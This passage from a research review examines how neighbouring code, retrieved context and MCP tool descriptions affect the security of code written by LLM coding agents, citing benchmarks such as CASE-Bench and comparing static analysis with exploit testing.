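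All five projects are public, so the models may have seen the original code in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs, but failed because the test environment had no network access. GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned recalling the original code in 64% of runs. The insecure examples still influenced the code the models wrote, regardless of what they remembered.

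### Telling agents to follow the style, or to be careful

The researchers repeated the experiments with three additions to the prompt. The first told the agent to explore how the existing code was organised and follow its structure and style. The second told it to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. The third was a generic one-sentence security hint to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.

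| Addition to the prompt | Effect in web backends | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings in C/C++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Insecure neighbours: −3.4 points; secure neighbours: +4.4 points (averages) | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | Both effects grow | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful | Both effects are smaller than with the style instruction | 11 to 32 points |
| Generic security hint, with the style instruction in backends only | Less harm, and little or no benefit from secure neighbours | 11 to 32 points |

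The last two rows share one range, which covers both the hint and the warning. Neither was better for every agent. In C/C++, the hint narrowed the gap more for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the warning narrowed it more for the two OpenAI models.

The style instruction is the most worrying of the three because it is such an ordinary request. In the backend experiment, it doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code for GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Many instruction files contain rules about code style, and a rule to match the existing code may well have a similar effect, though the researchers put their instruction in the prompt and didn't test instruction files.

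The warning had mixed results in the backends. Compared with the default prompt, it brought Opus 5 back to its level with no neighbours, partly helped GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible reason is that the warning, unlike the default prompt, also told the agents where the other applications were. This may have led agents to read insecure code they would otherwise have ignored.

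The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours for all three agents, compared with the style instruction. Sun and colleagues think the warning made the agents rely less on all neighbouring code, which is easier than judging each pattern and copying only the secure ones. This explanation fits the data, but they didn't measure how closely the agents' code resembled the neighbours' under each prompt.

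The security hint seems to work differently. It substantially improved the backends that agents wrote with no neighbours, so it does more than discourage copying. If the hint already leads an agent to add a safeguard, a neighbour with the same safeguard makes little difference. But the hint did not remove the effect of bad examples. With the hint and secure surroundings, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 100 of its C/C++ attempts, so it could evidently write all 20 functions securely. With insecure surroundings, it succeeded in only 68.

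### Asking the agents afterwards

The researchers also tested whether the agents had missed the weakness or had seen it and copied the code anyway. They took the vulnerable C/C++ patches that three agents had written in insecure surroundings with the default prompt, and continued each conversation in two separate branches. In one branch they asked whether the new code contained any bugs, and in the other they asked why the agent had written it that way.

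| Model | Identified the target weakness | Said it had followed similarly vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% |

The researchers read the answers themselves and counted a review only if it named the specific weakness. Agents rarely mentioned the weakness unless they were asked such a question. Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in the closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable patches, Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

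Sun and colleagues describe this as a gap between what agents know and what they do. The first column is good evidence that the agents can find these weaknesses in their own code when asked, but it doesn't show that they were aware of them while writing, because nothing in the original task told them to look for bugs. There is also no figure for how often the agents would report the same weakness in a secure patch, so some of the hits may come from agents listing many possible problems. The researchers suggest a separate review step after the agent has finished, which still looks worthwhile.

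The second column is weaker evidence. When a model explains its patch, it has the whole conversation in its context, including the files it opened and the patch itself. It could easily write "I followed the function in the other file" whether or not that is how it produced the code. An agent that had copied a secure function would presumably give the same explanation. The 76.5% is therefore not a measure of the share of weaknesses that copying caused.

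The experiment gives a better estimate of that share because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote about itself. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58 times in insecure surroundings and nine times in secure ones, so about 49 of the 58 failures would not have happened if the related code had been secure. In the OpenSC runs, the agent also said which code it was going to reuse before it made the edit, which is stronger evidence than a later explanation. The answers to the follow-up questions agree with both findings and are best treated as support for what the comparison had already established.

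### Older results from code completion

The basic effect was known before coding agents existed. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) studied an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code at the cursor. In one test, Copilot completed a function that deletes an email address from a database, a task that carries a risk of SQL injection. It produced up to 25 different suggestions for each of 17 variants of the prompt.

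With the original prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When the researchers added a secure database function above the cursor, none of 18 suggestions was vulnerable, and when they added a vulnerable one, 17 of 18 were. The other changes, which included new comments, spelling mistakes and a different database library, had much smaller effects. A comment asking for the function "in a secure manner" did not help, and 10 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable.

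The Copilot test covered only one function and one class of weakness, and the researchers didn't check whether the suggestions worked. The result is also unsurprising, because a completion model continues the text before it, which here was a vulnerable function. An agent can search the whole repository, choose which file to follow, run the program and revise its code, so it could do better. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, current agents still tended to copy, though much less completely. The security hint helped considerably, unlike the comment in the Copilot test.

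In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied next-edit suggestions, which fall between code completion and agents. The code editor proposes a change on its own, based on what the developer has just typed, viewed or deleted, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. The researchers placed insecure code or secrets in one part of the tool's context at a time and checked whether the suggestion reproduced the problem. They tested Zeta, an open model used in the Zed editor, and then tested the editors Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed by hand.

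When the recent edits included insecure code, 33% of Zeta's suggestions were insecure, compared with an average of 55% in the four editors. When another file contained insecure test code, all suggestions from Zeta and the four editors were insecure. When a simulated developer typed a password into the code and immediately undid the edit, Zeta suggested the password again every time, and the four editors did so in 90% of cases.

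Most of these percentages are hard to interpret. Each part of the context was tested with a different kind of weakness, so the results don't show which part is the most dangerous. There was also no matching run with clean context, and the models often wrote weak code even without a bad example. When the nearby code gave no hint about which encryption method to use, 90% of Zeta's suggestions were weak. The password result doesn't need a clean run for comparison, because the model could not have guessed that particular password. It must have come from the edit history, which includes changes the developer has undone. A coding agent's context doesn't include undone keystrokes by default, but it does keep the files the agent has read and the attempts it has abandoned.

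### Do weaknesses build up over time?

Once a project accepts a vulnerable patch, that patch becomes existing code for the next task. Sun and colleagues argue that this can start a cycle in which each copied weakness serves as an example for more, so that the least careful contributor sets the standard for the most capable agents. They infer this cycle from experiments that, as they acknowledge, cover only "one implementation step".

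The inference is partly right, but the measured effect doesn't imply a runaway decline. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest effect, with new code that was insecure 9% of the time when all the related code was secure and 58% of the time when none of it was. If the risk rises in proportion to the share of related code that is insecure, that share would climb slowly from zero in a clean project and level off at about 18%, where new code would be insecure as often as the old code. In a project where half the related code was insecure, only about a third of the new code would be, so the share would fall.

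On these assumptions, copying roughly doubles the proportion of insecure code, from 9% to 18%, where it levels off. That would be a serious problem, and the total number of weaknesses would keep growing with the project. The true proportion may differ. Some parts of a project could become much worse than 18% if a single bad example is enough to mislead an agent, or if agents always copy from the nearest file. Repairing weaknesses and rejecting vulnerable patches in review would lower the proportion.

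Review may not help much. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 58.2% of pull requests written by agents in popular GitHub repositories received no explicit review. In a survey by Lyu and colleagues, only 12.3% of 269 respondents said they explicitly checked the security of next-edit suggestions.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten secure pieces of C and Java code and had it "improve" each one ten times in a row, with no human review. The average number of vulnerabilities per piece rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. Of the four kinds of request they used, requests for new features led to the most vulnerabilities (158 in total) and requests for better security to the fewest (38).

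Flaws did accumulate here, but copying had little to do with it. GPT-4o kept rewriting the same code, and many of the flaws came from its changes, such as removing a bounds check to make a function faster. The code also became more complex over the rounds, and more complex code tended to have more vulnerabilities. GPT-4o is also much older than the models Sun and colleagues tested.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) suggests that the size of the decline depends heavily on how it is measured. It reports security degradation of at most 10.5% for any model when a static analysis tool checked the code for known insecure patterns. When a language model reviewed the same kind of iterations for reliability, the figures were above 40%, including 46.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The analysis tool may miss subtle problems, and the reviewing model may report problems that aren't there. Without working exploits, it is hard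 to know which figure is more accurate.

Tests that run the code give clearer evidence, though over a shorter period. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) split single coding tasks into three successive requests and tested the final program for function and security. For Codex with GPT-5, asking for the features one after another cut the share of correct and secure programs from 50.1% to 29.0%. Most of the drop came from programs that no longer worked. Programs that worked but were insecure hardly changed as a share of the total, from 15.1% to 15.9%. But because fewer programs worked, the insecure share of working programs rose from 23% to 35%. A developer who discards programs that fail the functional tests would therefore keep a riskier set. For Codex, this share did not rise in the same way when the later requests only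 reorganised the code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing agents on a growing project. Agents had to repeatedly extend their own earlier solutions as the specification changed, across 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. Their code became more bloated and harder to maintain as they went on, and it deteriorated more often than code in 473 human-written repositories. This makes it plausible that agents build on their own bad decisions. But the study measured code quality, not security, so it doesn't show whether missing safeguards spread in the same way.

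Guo and colleagues tested whether agents that fix a weakness are less likely to introduce it later, and found almost no difference. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all with the model Qwen3.6, through 14 sequences of tasks. The agents fixed 85.7% of the vulnerabilities when they saw the failing security tests. In a new session, they then introduced the same CWE class in 26.7% of later attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never made the fix.

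Fixing a flaw did help while the fix was still in the context. Straight after the fix, the rate fell from 36.7% to 13.9% on a variant of the same problem, but it didn't fall at all on a different problem with the same class of weakness. This resembles the C/C++ experiment, where the example that mattered closely matched the missing code. Insecure code could not build up in one repository during these sequences, so they don't test the cycle directly. They do suggest that an agent starting a new session won't have last week's repair in its context, and that the repaired code can help make the next function secure only if the agent finds it and the two are similar enough. The agent can just as easily find a vulnerable copy left elsewhere in the project, which supports Sun and colleagues' advice to fix known weaknesses before giving an agent new work.

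## Which retrieved context makes code more or less secure?

The image library libjpeg-turbo includes cjpeg, a program that converts images to JPEG. In two versions, a specially made GIF file could make cjpeg divide by zero and crash, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-20205*. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public list of known vulnerabilities.) The GIF reader did not check that the image's width and height were nonzero, although readers for other formats in the same project, including the Targa reader, already did.

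In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) removed the faulty code from a project's GIF reader and had GPT-5.4 rewrite it from a description that didn't mention zero dimensions. They repeated this with different selections of the project's code in the context. With four selections that lacked a zero check, the new code passed all its functional tests, but an exploit using a GIF of zero width succeeded in every run. Another selection happened to include the Targa reader's check for zero dimensions. The model copied that check, and the exploit failed in every run.

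The retrieval method picked the Targa reader because its code resembled the GIF reader's, and it could just as easily have picked a similar reader with no check. Sun and colleagues changed the code in the repository, while Yu and colleagues changed only which parts of it were given to the model. The designer of a coding agent can control that selection.

### How CASE-Bench works

The GIF reader is one of 145 tasks in their benchmark, CASE-Bench. The tasks come from 144 real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects and cover seven languages and 28 CWE classes. For each task, the researchers took the project as it stood just before the developers fixed the vulnerability and removed the code that the fix changed, typically about ten lines. They described what the missing code should do, without naming any attack or defence. The model gets this description, the rest of the file and a selection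 of other code from the repository.

The researchers then build each generated patch, run functional tests on it and attack it with a proof-of-concept exploit. They confirmed that the tests pass on both the vulnerable and the fixed version of every project, that the exploit works only on the vulnerable one, and that code which refuses every request fails the tests. A reviewer who hadn't seen the historical fix wrote another secure solution for each task, and 143 of the 145 passed all the checks, so a model can succeed without reproducing that fix. These tests check function much more strictly than the C/C++ experiment by Sun and colleagues, where a patch only had to build.

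The study compared 13 methods of choosing context, each limited to 8,000 tokens. Eleven are meant to produce working code, by searching for similar code, following the file's imports, or using the search tools of an agent such as Claude Code. The other two, CodeGuarder and source-to-sink retrieval, are meant to make the code secure.

There were also six controls:

- the target file alone
- files found by text search plus the README, which is the setup of an earlier benchmark, *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025)
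- as much of the repository as fits in a window of 128,000 tokens
- the target file with a general reminder about security
- the target file with security code from an unrelated project, as a placebo
- a reference context, containing the safeguards and the path of the untrusted data that experts had marked by hand

Six models attempted every task three times in each of these 19 conditions, which makes 49,590 attempts.

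### Most of the extra working code is exploitable

Every program that passes the functional tests either resists the exploit or doesn't, so the functional pass rate is the sum of the secure pass rate and the share that is correct but exploitable. These are the results for ten of the conditions:

| Context | Passes functional tests | Correct and secure | Correct but exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
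| Target file only | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| Security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% |
| Placebo | 56.2% | 12.9% | 43.3% |
| Repository, up to 128,000 tokens | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% |
| CCEval-BM25 | 60.3% | 11.5% | 48.8% |
| ProCC-Multi | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% |
| ClaudeCode-Ret | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| CodeGuarder | 58.8% | 16.8% | 42.0% |
| Source-to-sink | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Reference context | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

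ProCC-Multi, which chooses among several search methods, produced the most working code. Compared with the target file alone, it raised the functional pass rate by 8.2 points, from 56.9% to 65.1%, but the secure pass rate by only 2.3 points, from 12.6% to 14.9%. The other 5.9 points, or 72% of the gain, are programs that work but that an attacker can exploit. CCEval-BM25, which searches for matching text, also produced more working programs than the target file alone, but fewer secure ones, so its entire gain was exploitable code.

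Every task comes from a place where human developers had already made a security mistake, and the models get no hint that one is possible, so the 12.6% baseline is not an estimate of how often models write secure code in general. The comparisons between contexts are more informative than the absolute rates.

None of the eleven methods that aim at working code differed significantly from the target file alone in secure pass rate. The best of them, ClaudeCode-Ret, in which Claude Code selects the context, gained 3.7 points (p = 0.19). Such methods may still have an effect, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more. The researchers planned 18 comparisons and corrected the p-values for that number. Only two were significant. Source-to-sink retrieval beat the target file alone by 5.5 points (p = 0.006), and the reference context beat ClaudeCode-Ret by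 8.5 points (p = 0.001).

Yu and colleagues attribute the weak security gains to what the methods search for. A query built from the description and the surrounding code captures what the new code should do, but not the rule it must follow. The code that enforces the rule is often in a central module and looks nothing like the target. A search for similar code first finds older functions that break the rule, because they closely resemble the target.

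### Following the data from source to sink

Source-to-sink retrieval ignores resemblance and traces how untrusted data moves through the program. A source is a place where such data enters, and a sink is an operation where it can do damage. The method uses CodeQL and Joern, two tools for static analysis, which means examining code without running it. For the invoicing company's export endpoint, it would work roughly as follows:

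1. It finds the two ends of the path. The source is the invoice number in the customer's request, which flows into the missing code. The sink is the database query that fetches the invoice with that number.
2. It collects the paths between them, going at most two function calls away, along with their guards. A guard is a condition that decides whether the program reaches the sink.
3. In a web application, it also links the endpoint to the forms that call it. It recognises a guard by its effect, such as ending the request when a permission check fails, so nobody has to list the project's own permission functions in advance. If the company's invoice page checks ownership before it shows the download button, the method can find that check.
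4. It adds the shortest paths to the context first, each with its guards ahead of the other code, until it reaches the token limit.
5. If it finds no path, it adds nothing, and the model gets only the target file.

The resulting contexts averaged 4,100 tokens, compared with more than 7,000 for most of the similarity searches. They produced a gain of 5.5 points, about 45% of the 12.2-point gain from the reference context.

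Source-to-sink retrieval had the greatest advantage where security depended on a project-specific rule. In those 37 tasks, it raised the secure pass rate by 7.4 points, while ClaudeCode-Ret raised it by 0.8. Where an ordinary language feature was enough to make the code secure, both raised the rate by about 2 points. A general-purpose search may therefore do nearly as well when the code needs only a bounds check, but it is a poor way to find project-specific rules, such as who may read a patient's record.

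There is fairly good evidence that the guards in the retrieved paths account for most of the gain from source-to-sink retrieval. In a follow-up with three models, removing the guards shrank the gain from 6.0 points to 1.2. Any security-related text may make a model more careful, whether or not it applies to the task, but this is unlikely to explain much because the placebo added only 0.3 points. Source-to-sink retrieval did better than both the reminder and the placebo, though neither difference was significant after correction.

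### General security knowledge

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CodeGuarder, which draws lessons from a database of vulnerabilities that other projects have fixed. For each vulnerability, a language model writes down what the code was for, why it was vulnerable and how the developers fixed it. CodeGuarder splits each new request into smaller steps, such as allocating memory and copying a string, and looks up past vulnerabilities in code that did similar things. It then ranks the steps by risk and adds the lessons for the five riskiest to the prompt.

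In Lin and colleagues' own evaluation, CodeGuarder raised the share of secure programs from 60.8% to 73.1%, averaged over four models and four languages. In CASE-Bench it added 4.2 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The benchmarks and models differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. Lin and colleagues judged security with a static detector and had no functional tests for those tasks. Instead, they measured how similar the generated code's text was to a reference solution, which can't show whether a program works.

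CodeGuarder did best on memory safety, with a secure pass rate of 21.8%, compared with 16.2% for the target file alone. On the 25 access-control tasks, it reached only 3.1%, while source-to-sink retrieval reached 9.3% and the reference context reached 17.6%. A lesson about buffer overflows applies to any C program, but no other project's history contains the invoicing company's rules on who may see which invoice.

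CodeGuarder's ranking may make this worse. Lin and colleagues weight each past vulnerability by how often its type appeared in an earlier study of model-written code, in which memory errors were by far the most common. A null-pointer error gets a weight of 0.40, while any type absent from that study, including Missing Authorization, gets 0.01. An authorization step in a request would therefore tend to rank low, and CodeGuarder might drop the lessons for that step before they reach the model.

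### The same approach in Java

Retrieving code by data flow worked less well in an earlier benchmark, *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 105 tasks from 30 Java projects. It compared two methods that search for similar code with one that used CodeQL to retrieve the functions on the data-flow path of the known vulnerability. All three often helped the models write working code but had little effect on security, and the data-flow method gave inconsistent results. Wang and colleagues think the data-flow method was too narrow because it left out helper functions and class definitions that the new code needed to compile.

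In CASE-Bench, source-to-sink retrieval raised both the functional and the secure pass rates. One likely reason is that every prompt includes the whole target file, so the model already has much of what it needs to write code that compiles.

RealSec-bench is also weak evidence about small differences between methods. No model produced correct and secure code for more than 8% of the tasks. With 105 tasks, each task is about one percentage point, so a few lucky attempts can change which method scores higher. More than half the tasks concern log injection, in which an attacker gets input, such as a forged entry, into a program's log files. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old. The two studies do agree that methods built to find similar code help correctness more than security.

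### Changing one piece at a time

Two retrieval methods differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which part of the context matters. Yu and colleagues therefore edited one piece of the reference context at a time and reran three of the models. They report these results as estimates and did not test them for significance.

Removing one kind of safeguard at a time from the prompt lowered the secure pass rate by 3.9 to 8.1 points. The largest drop came from removing a safe function that the project provides for the task. Removing input validation code lowered the rate by 6.7 points, and removing the access policy lowered it by 5.2 points overall and 11.3 on access-control tasks. Replacing the safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length produced nearly the same drops (3.6 to 7.7 points), so they came from losing the safeguard rather than from shortening the prompt.

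A safe function also shows the model how to do the task, which helps explain why roughly 40% of the secure programs that were lost stopped working altogether. The rest still worked but had become exploitable.

Adding an insecure example to the reference context made code less secure even when the context still contained the safeguard. In the 74 tasks where the project contained an insecure example, inserting one raised the share of correct but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points. Inserting irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by only 0.6 points.

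All the exemplars were existing code from the projects themselves, not planted by an attacker. The effect is much smaller than the 35-point gap measured in C/C++ projects by Sun and colleagues, who made all the related code insecure at once. Here the model had both a good example and a bad one, and sometimes followed the bad one.

The researchers also made the opposite edit, adding the missing safeguards to the contexts that ClaudeCode-Ret had chosen. This raised the secure pass rate by 5.9 points, more than ClaudeCode-Ret had gained over the target file.

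### Length, position and names

Retrieving more code helps only up to a point. ReACC-Hybrid, the method that found the Targa check, had a secure pass rate of 16.6% with 8,000 tokens of context and 14.6% with 32,000. The rate was 13.5% when the same three models were given only the target file. The larger contexts contained more of the functions that the real fix used, but the share of contexts with an insecure example also grew, from 41% to 90%.

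Longer context alone did little to make the code less secure. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the end of the reference context raised the share of exploitable code by at most 0.9 percentage points. ReACC-Hybrid's decline is therefore probably due more to the bad examples that a wider search brings in, although the researchers show only that the decline and the bad examples occur together.

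The safeguard's position matters mainly in long contexts. Putting it in the middle made results 0.6 points worse in a context of 4,000 tokens and 5.9 points worse in one of 64,000. Earlier research also found that language models are worse at using material in the middle of long inputs.

Giving the safeguard a neutral name throughout the repository also lowered the secure pass rate by 3.1 points, even though the code's behaviour didn't change. The drop was larger for web tasks (4.6 points) than for memory safety tasks (1.2 points). A name such as `check_permission` seems to help models recognise what a function is for. A bounds check is easier to recognise without a name because the comparison is there in the code.

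### What agents look for

The methods so far give the model a fixed selection of code, while an agent searches the repository on its own. The researchers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and the open-source SWE-agent with either Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The agents could explore and run the whole repository but edit only the missing part.

They wrote working code more often than the same model did with the best fixed selection, by 2.7 to 7.1 points. Their secure pass rates were nearly the same, from 1.3 points lower to 0.5 points higher, even though they read 16 to 26 times as much code as an 8,000-token context holds and cost more than ten times as much per task.

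The agents' searches help explain why. The relevant safeguard appeared in the results of their tool calls in only 27% to 36% of runs. Where the project had an insecure exemplar, that exemplar appeared in 43% to 51% of runs. Of the search queries, 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept, or 13% if we include queries that had a security purpose but used other words. The low figure isn't surprising, since the agents had no instruction to think about security, but most developers' requests don't mention security either.

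The code was secure in 34.5% of runs where the agent found and used the safeguard, 15.8% of runs where it found the safeguard but didn't use it, and 12.7% of runs where it never found it. The agent left the safeguard unused in 41% of the runs where it found it, so about 27% of all the runs where it found the safeguard were secure. Some of the difference between 27% and 12.7% may be because safeguards are easier to find in easier tasks, so it doesn't show how much better searching would help. The experiments that added and removed safeguards are better evidence that safeguards matter.

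Agents did considerably better in another benchmark. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models and 15 combinations of agent and model on 318 C and C++ tasks, using the project's own tests and an exploit for each task. GPT-5 wrote correct and secure code in 39.3% of tasks when given five retrieved functions, and in 51.3% when used in an agent called OpenHands.

Shen and colleagues' weaker baseline may be part of the reason, since they compared their agents with one simple text search, while Yu and colleagues used the best method for each model. The tasks were also in C and C++, and the exploits tested for crashes, so few of them would have depended on a project's permission rules. Even so, most of the improvement was functional. GPT-5 produced working programs for 79.6% of tasks, up from 54.1%, but the secure share of those programs fell from 73% to 64%, so just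 over half of the additional working programs were exploitable.

### Finding the rule is not enough

OpenEMR is open-source software for medical records. Until developers fixed the flaw in 2022, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record through one of its pages, because the page didn't check for the necessary permission (CVE-2022-2732). The correct permission appeared in only one other place, on the patient's overview page, where it controlled whether the amendments section was shown. The page the models had to complete contained a check for a different permission, which only controlled how the form looked. The pages for listing and printing amendments had no permission checks.

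Each kind of context had 18 attempts, three from each of the six models:

| Context | Secure attempts out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Target file only | 0 |
| CodeGuarder | 1 |
| ClaudeCode-Ret | 3 |
| Source-to-sink | 6 |
| Reference context | 12 |

The general advice from CodeGuarder led models to add the wrong check. Some versions required only a login, which the attacker has. Others required administrator rights, which shut out the clinician who is supposed to use the page. ClaudeCode-Ret retrieved the overview page but placed it after the unprotected pages. Source-to-sink retrieval followed the request from the form to the database and found the permission along that path.

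The reference context contained the correct permission in all 18 attempts, but six still failed. In four of those six, the model wrote the right check but put it after the code that processed the request, so an unauthorised user would get an error message only after the record had changed.

The researchers chose OpenEMR because it was the access-control task on which the contexts differed most, so the differences there are larger than usual. But the last kind of failure is common elsewhere. The researchers labeled the 21,945 correct but exploitable programs by what had gone wrong, allowing more than one label per program, and compared the methods that aim at working code with the two that aim at security.

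| What went wrong | Methods for working code, per 100 attempts | Methods for security, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The context lacked the safeguard | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| The model omitted a generic defence | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| The code resembled an insecure exemplar in the context | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| The model did not use the safeguard | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| The model used the safeguard wrongly | 4.0 | 9.4 |

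With better retrieval, the safeguard was missing from the model's context less often, but models left it unused or misapplied it about twice as often. This is partly inevitable, since a model can only ignore or misapply a safeguard that is in its context. Even perfect retrieval would leave a large problem, because 37.5% of all attempts with the reference context were still correct but exploitable.

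More recent models may be better at applying what they find, although the newer ones that Sun and colleagues tested still copied insecure code.

### When security tests disagree

Many studies judge generated code by static analysis because it is cheap and needs no working exploit. Yu and colleagues also ran it on all 28,984 programs that had passed their functional tests, using queries specific to each weakness, and compared the verdicts with those of the exploits:

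| | Exploit failed | Exploit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis raised no alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Static analysis raised an alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

Static analysis and the exploit tests disagreed on 36.8% of the programs. Static analysis missed 40% of the exploitable programs, including some where a limit was wrong by one. It also flagged 27% of the programs that resisted the exploit. Some of those flags may be correct, because an exploit tests only one attack. For 40 tasks, the researchers wrote three variants of the exploit, and these broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original.

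Static analysis alarms were right 87% of the time and clean results were wrong 63% of the time, but both figures depend on how much of the code was vulnerable. In CASE-Bench, three quarters of the working programs were. If static analysis missed vulnerable code and flagged safe code at the same rates in a project where 10% of new functions were vulnerable, only about one alarm in five would be right, and about 6% of clean results would be wrong.

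Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, found a rate between these two. They ran two common analysis tools on 1,355 Python samples from collections of security-sensitive and vulnerable code, and the tools found no problems in 654. They then had a small model look for weaknesses in those 654 samples and try to exploit them. It got at least partial evidence of a working attack for 95 of them (14.5%). The true share could well be higher, because the model attacked only weaknesses it had identified itself. It could also be lower, because the same model wrote the exploits and judged whether they worked.

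The choice of test also changes which context looks best. Yu and colleagues ranked the 13 methods once by static analysis and once by exploits, and the two rankings agreed only moderately. ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder did better under static analysis, while ClaudeCode-Ret and source-to-sink retrieval did better under the exploits. Yu and colleagues suspect that code scores better in static analysis if it contains defensive patterns, whether or not these stop an attack. This may be one reason CodeGuarder did so well in its original evaluation.

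Missed vulnerabilities are also a problem for RealSec-bench, which relies mainly on CodeQL to assess security. In a manual review of 89 CodeQL alarms, only 44.9% were correct. Wang and colleagues added a panel of language models to reject false alarms, which raised the share of correct alarms to 81.7%. But the panel reviews only code that CodeQL has flagged, and all other code counts as secure. If CodeQL misses as large a share of vulnerabilities in Java as static analysis did in CASE-Bench, even the low security scores in RealSec-bench are too high.

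## What do MCP tool descriptions change?

Retrieval adds a project's own code to the context, while MCP servers add material from outside the project. The model decides when to request that material largely by reading each tool's description. A description rarely contains code that the agent could copy into a patch, so it affects the patch mostly indirectly, by influencing which tool the model picks and which arguments it passes. Those choices determine what the tool returns. In some harnesses the agent also writes programs that call the tools, and the description then affects how it writes those calls.

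Researchers have mostly measured how tool descriptions affect which tool an agent chooses, and that effect is large. The effect on whether the agent completes its task is smaller and less consistent. None of these researchers changed only a tool description and then tested the security of the code the agent wrote, so any link between descriptions and secure code is an inference. Most of the descriptions they studied came from developers who want their tools to work, and descriptions written by attackers raise different problems.

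### One tool, two descriptions

Suppose the invoice company's database server offers a tool called `find_invoices`. A vague description might be "Gets invoice data." A precise one might be "Returns all invoices for one customer, including cancelled ones. Takes the internal customer number, not the email address. Does not check who is asking."

With the vague description, the model might not use the tool while writing the export endpoint, and might guess the invoice format from older code. If it does call the tool, it may pass an email address and get an empty list. Even if it passes the right number, it has no warning that the list includes cancelled invoices, so the customer's spreadsheet may include them too.

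The last sentence of the precise description matters most for security. If the endpoint gets its data from the same function as the tool, the endpoint has to check who owns the invoices. The vague description gives no hint of this, while the precise one puts it in the model's context before the first call. The model could still ignore it, as models often ignored the safeguards in their context in CASE-Bench.

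### What counts as a faulty description

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 public MCP servers collected by March 2025. They extracted the tools' descriptions and the code behind them, then used a small language model, gpt-4o-mini, to look for mismatches and omissions and sort them into categories. They grouped these categories under four headings, with 18 kinds of fault in all.

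| Heading | What a good description does | Most common fault | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Makes clear what the tool is for and when to use it | Same tool name as other tools | 7,894 |
| Accuracy | Matches what the code does | Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 |
| Completeness | Covers parameters, return values and side effects | No description of the return value | 3,093 |
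| Conciseness | Leaves out clutter | Irrelevant details | 2,904 |

Repeated names affect about 73% of the collection, but a name such as `read_file` causes confusion only when an agent has access to two tools that share it. Descriptions that misstate what a parameter means or omit the return value are probably worse for a coding agent, because they lead the model to make bad calls or guess what a tool will return. The faults most clearly related to security are less common. Descriptions omitted something the tool's code did in 931 cases and a side effect in 773.

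Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, found at least one fault in the descriptions of 97.1% of 856 tools from 103 servers. Programmers use "smell" for a sign of poor quality that isn't strictly an error. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components, such as its purpose, limitations and examples, and a component with an average score below 3 counted as a fault. One low-scoring description, for the PayPal tool `create_invoice`, is just "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

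The 97.1% figure mostly reflects a demanding standard. That standard counts poor or missing examples as a fault, although removing examples from good descriptions did not significantly lower performance in the same team's later tests. It is more worrying that 56% of the descriptions failed to explain clearly what the tool does. Companies' official servers scored no better than volunteers' servers.

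### Which tool the agent picks

To test whether such faults matter, Wang and colleagues had a language model write tool descriptions for ten types of server. Each description was either good or poor under one heading, while the tool's code stayed the same. They generated 100 requests for each type, ranging from "Read file." to a detailed account of a problem with the file's full path, and started a new session for each request. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that gpt-4o-mini had to choose by the description.

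| Heading | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor | Difference | Difference for the briefest requests | Difference for the most detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points | 14.2 points | 9.5 points |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points | 6.3 points | 10.0 points |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points | 3.6 points | 8.3 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |

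The two largest differences, which the abstract gives as "+11.6%" and "+8.8%", are in percentage points. In relative terms, a clear statement of purpose nearly tripled how often the model chose the tool. The rates look low because the versions seem to have competed with each other. The eight overall rates add up to about 89%, which would make sense if all eight versions were available for each request and the model sometimes chose none.

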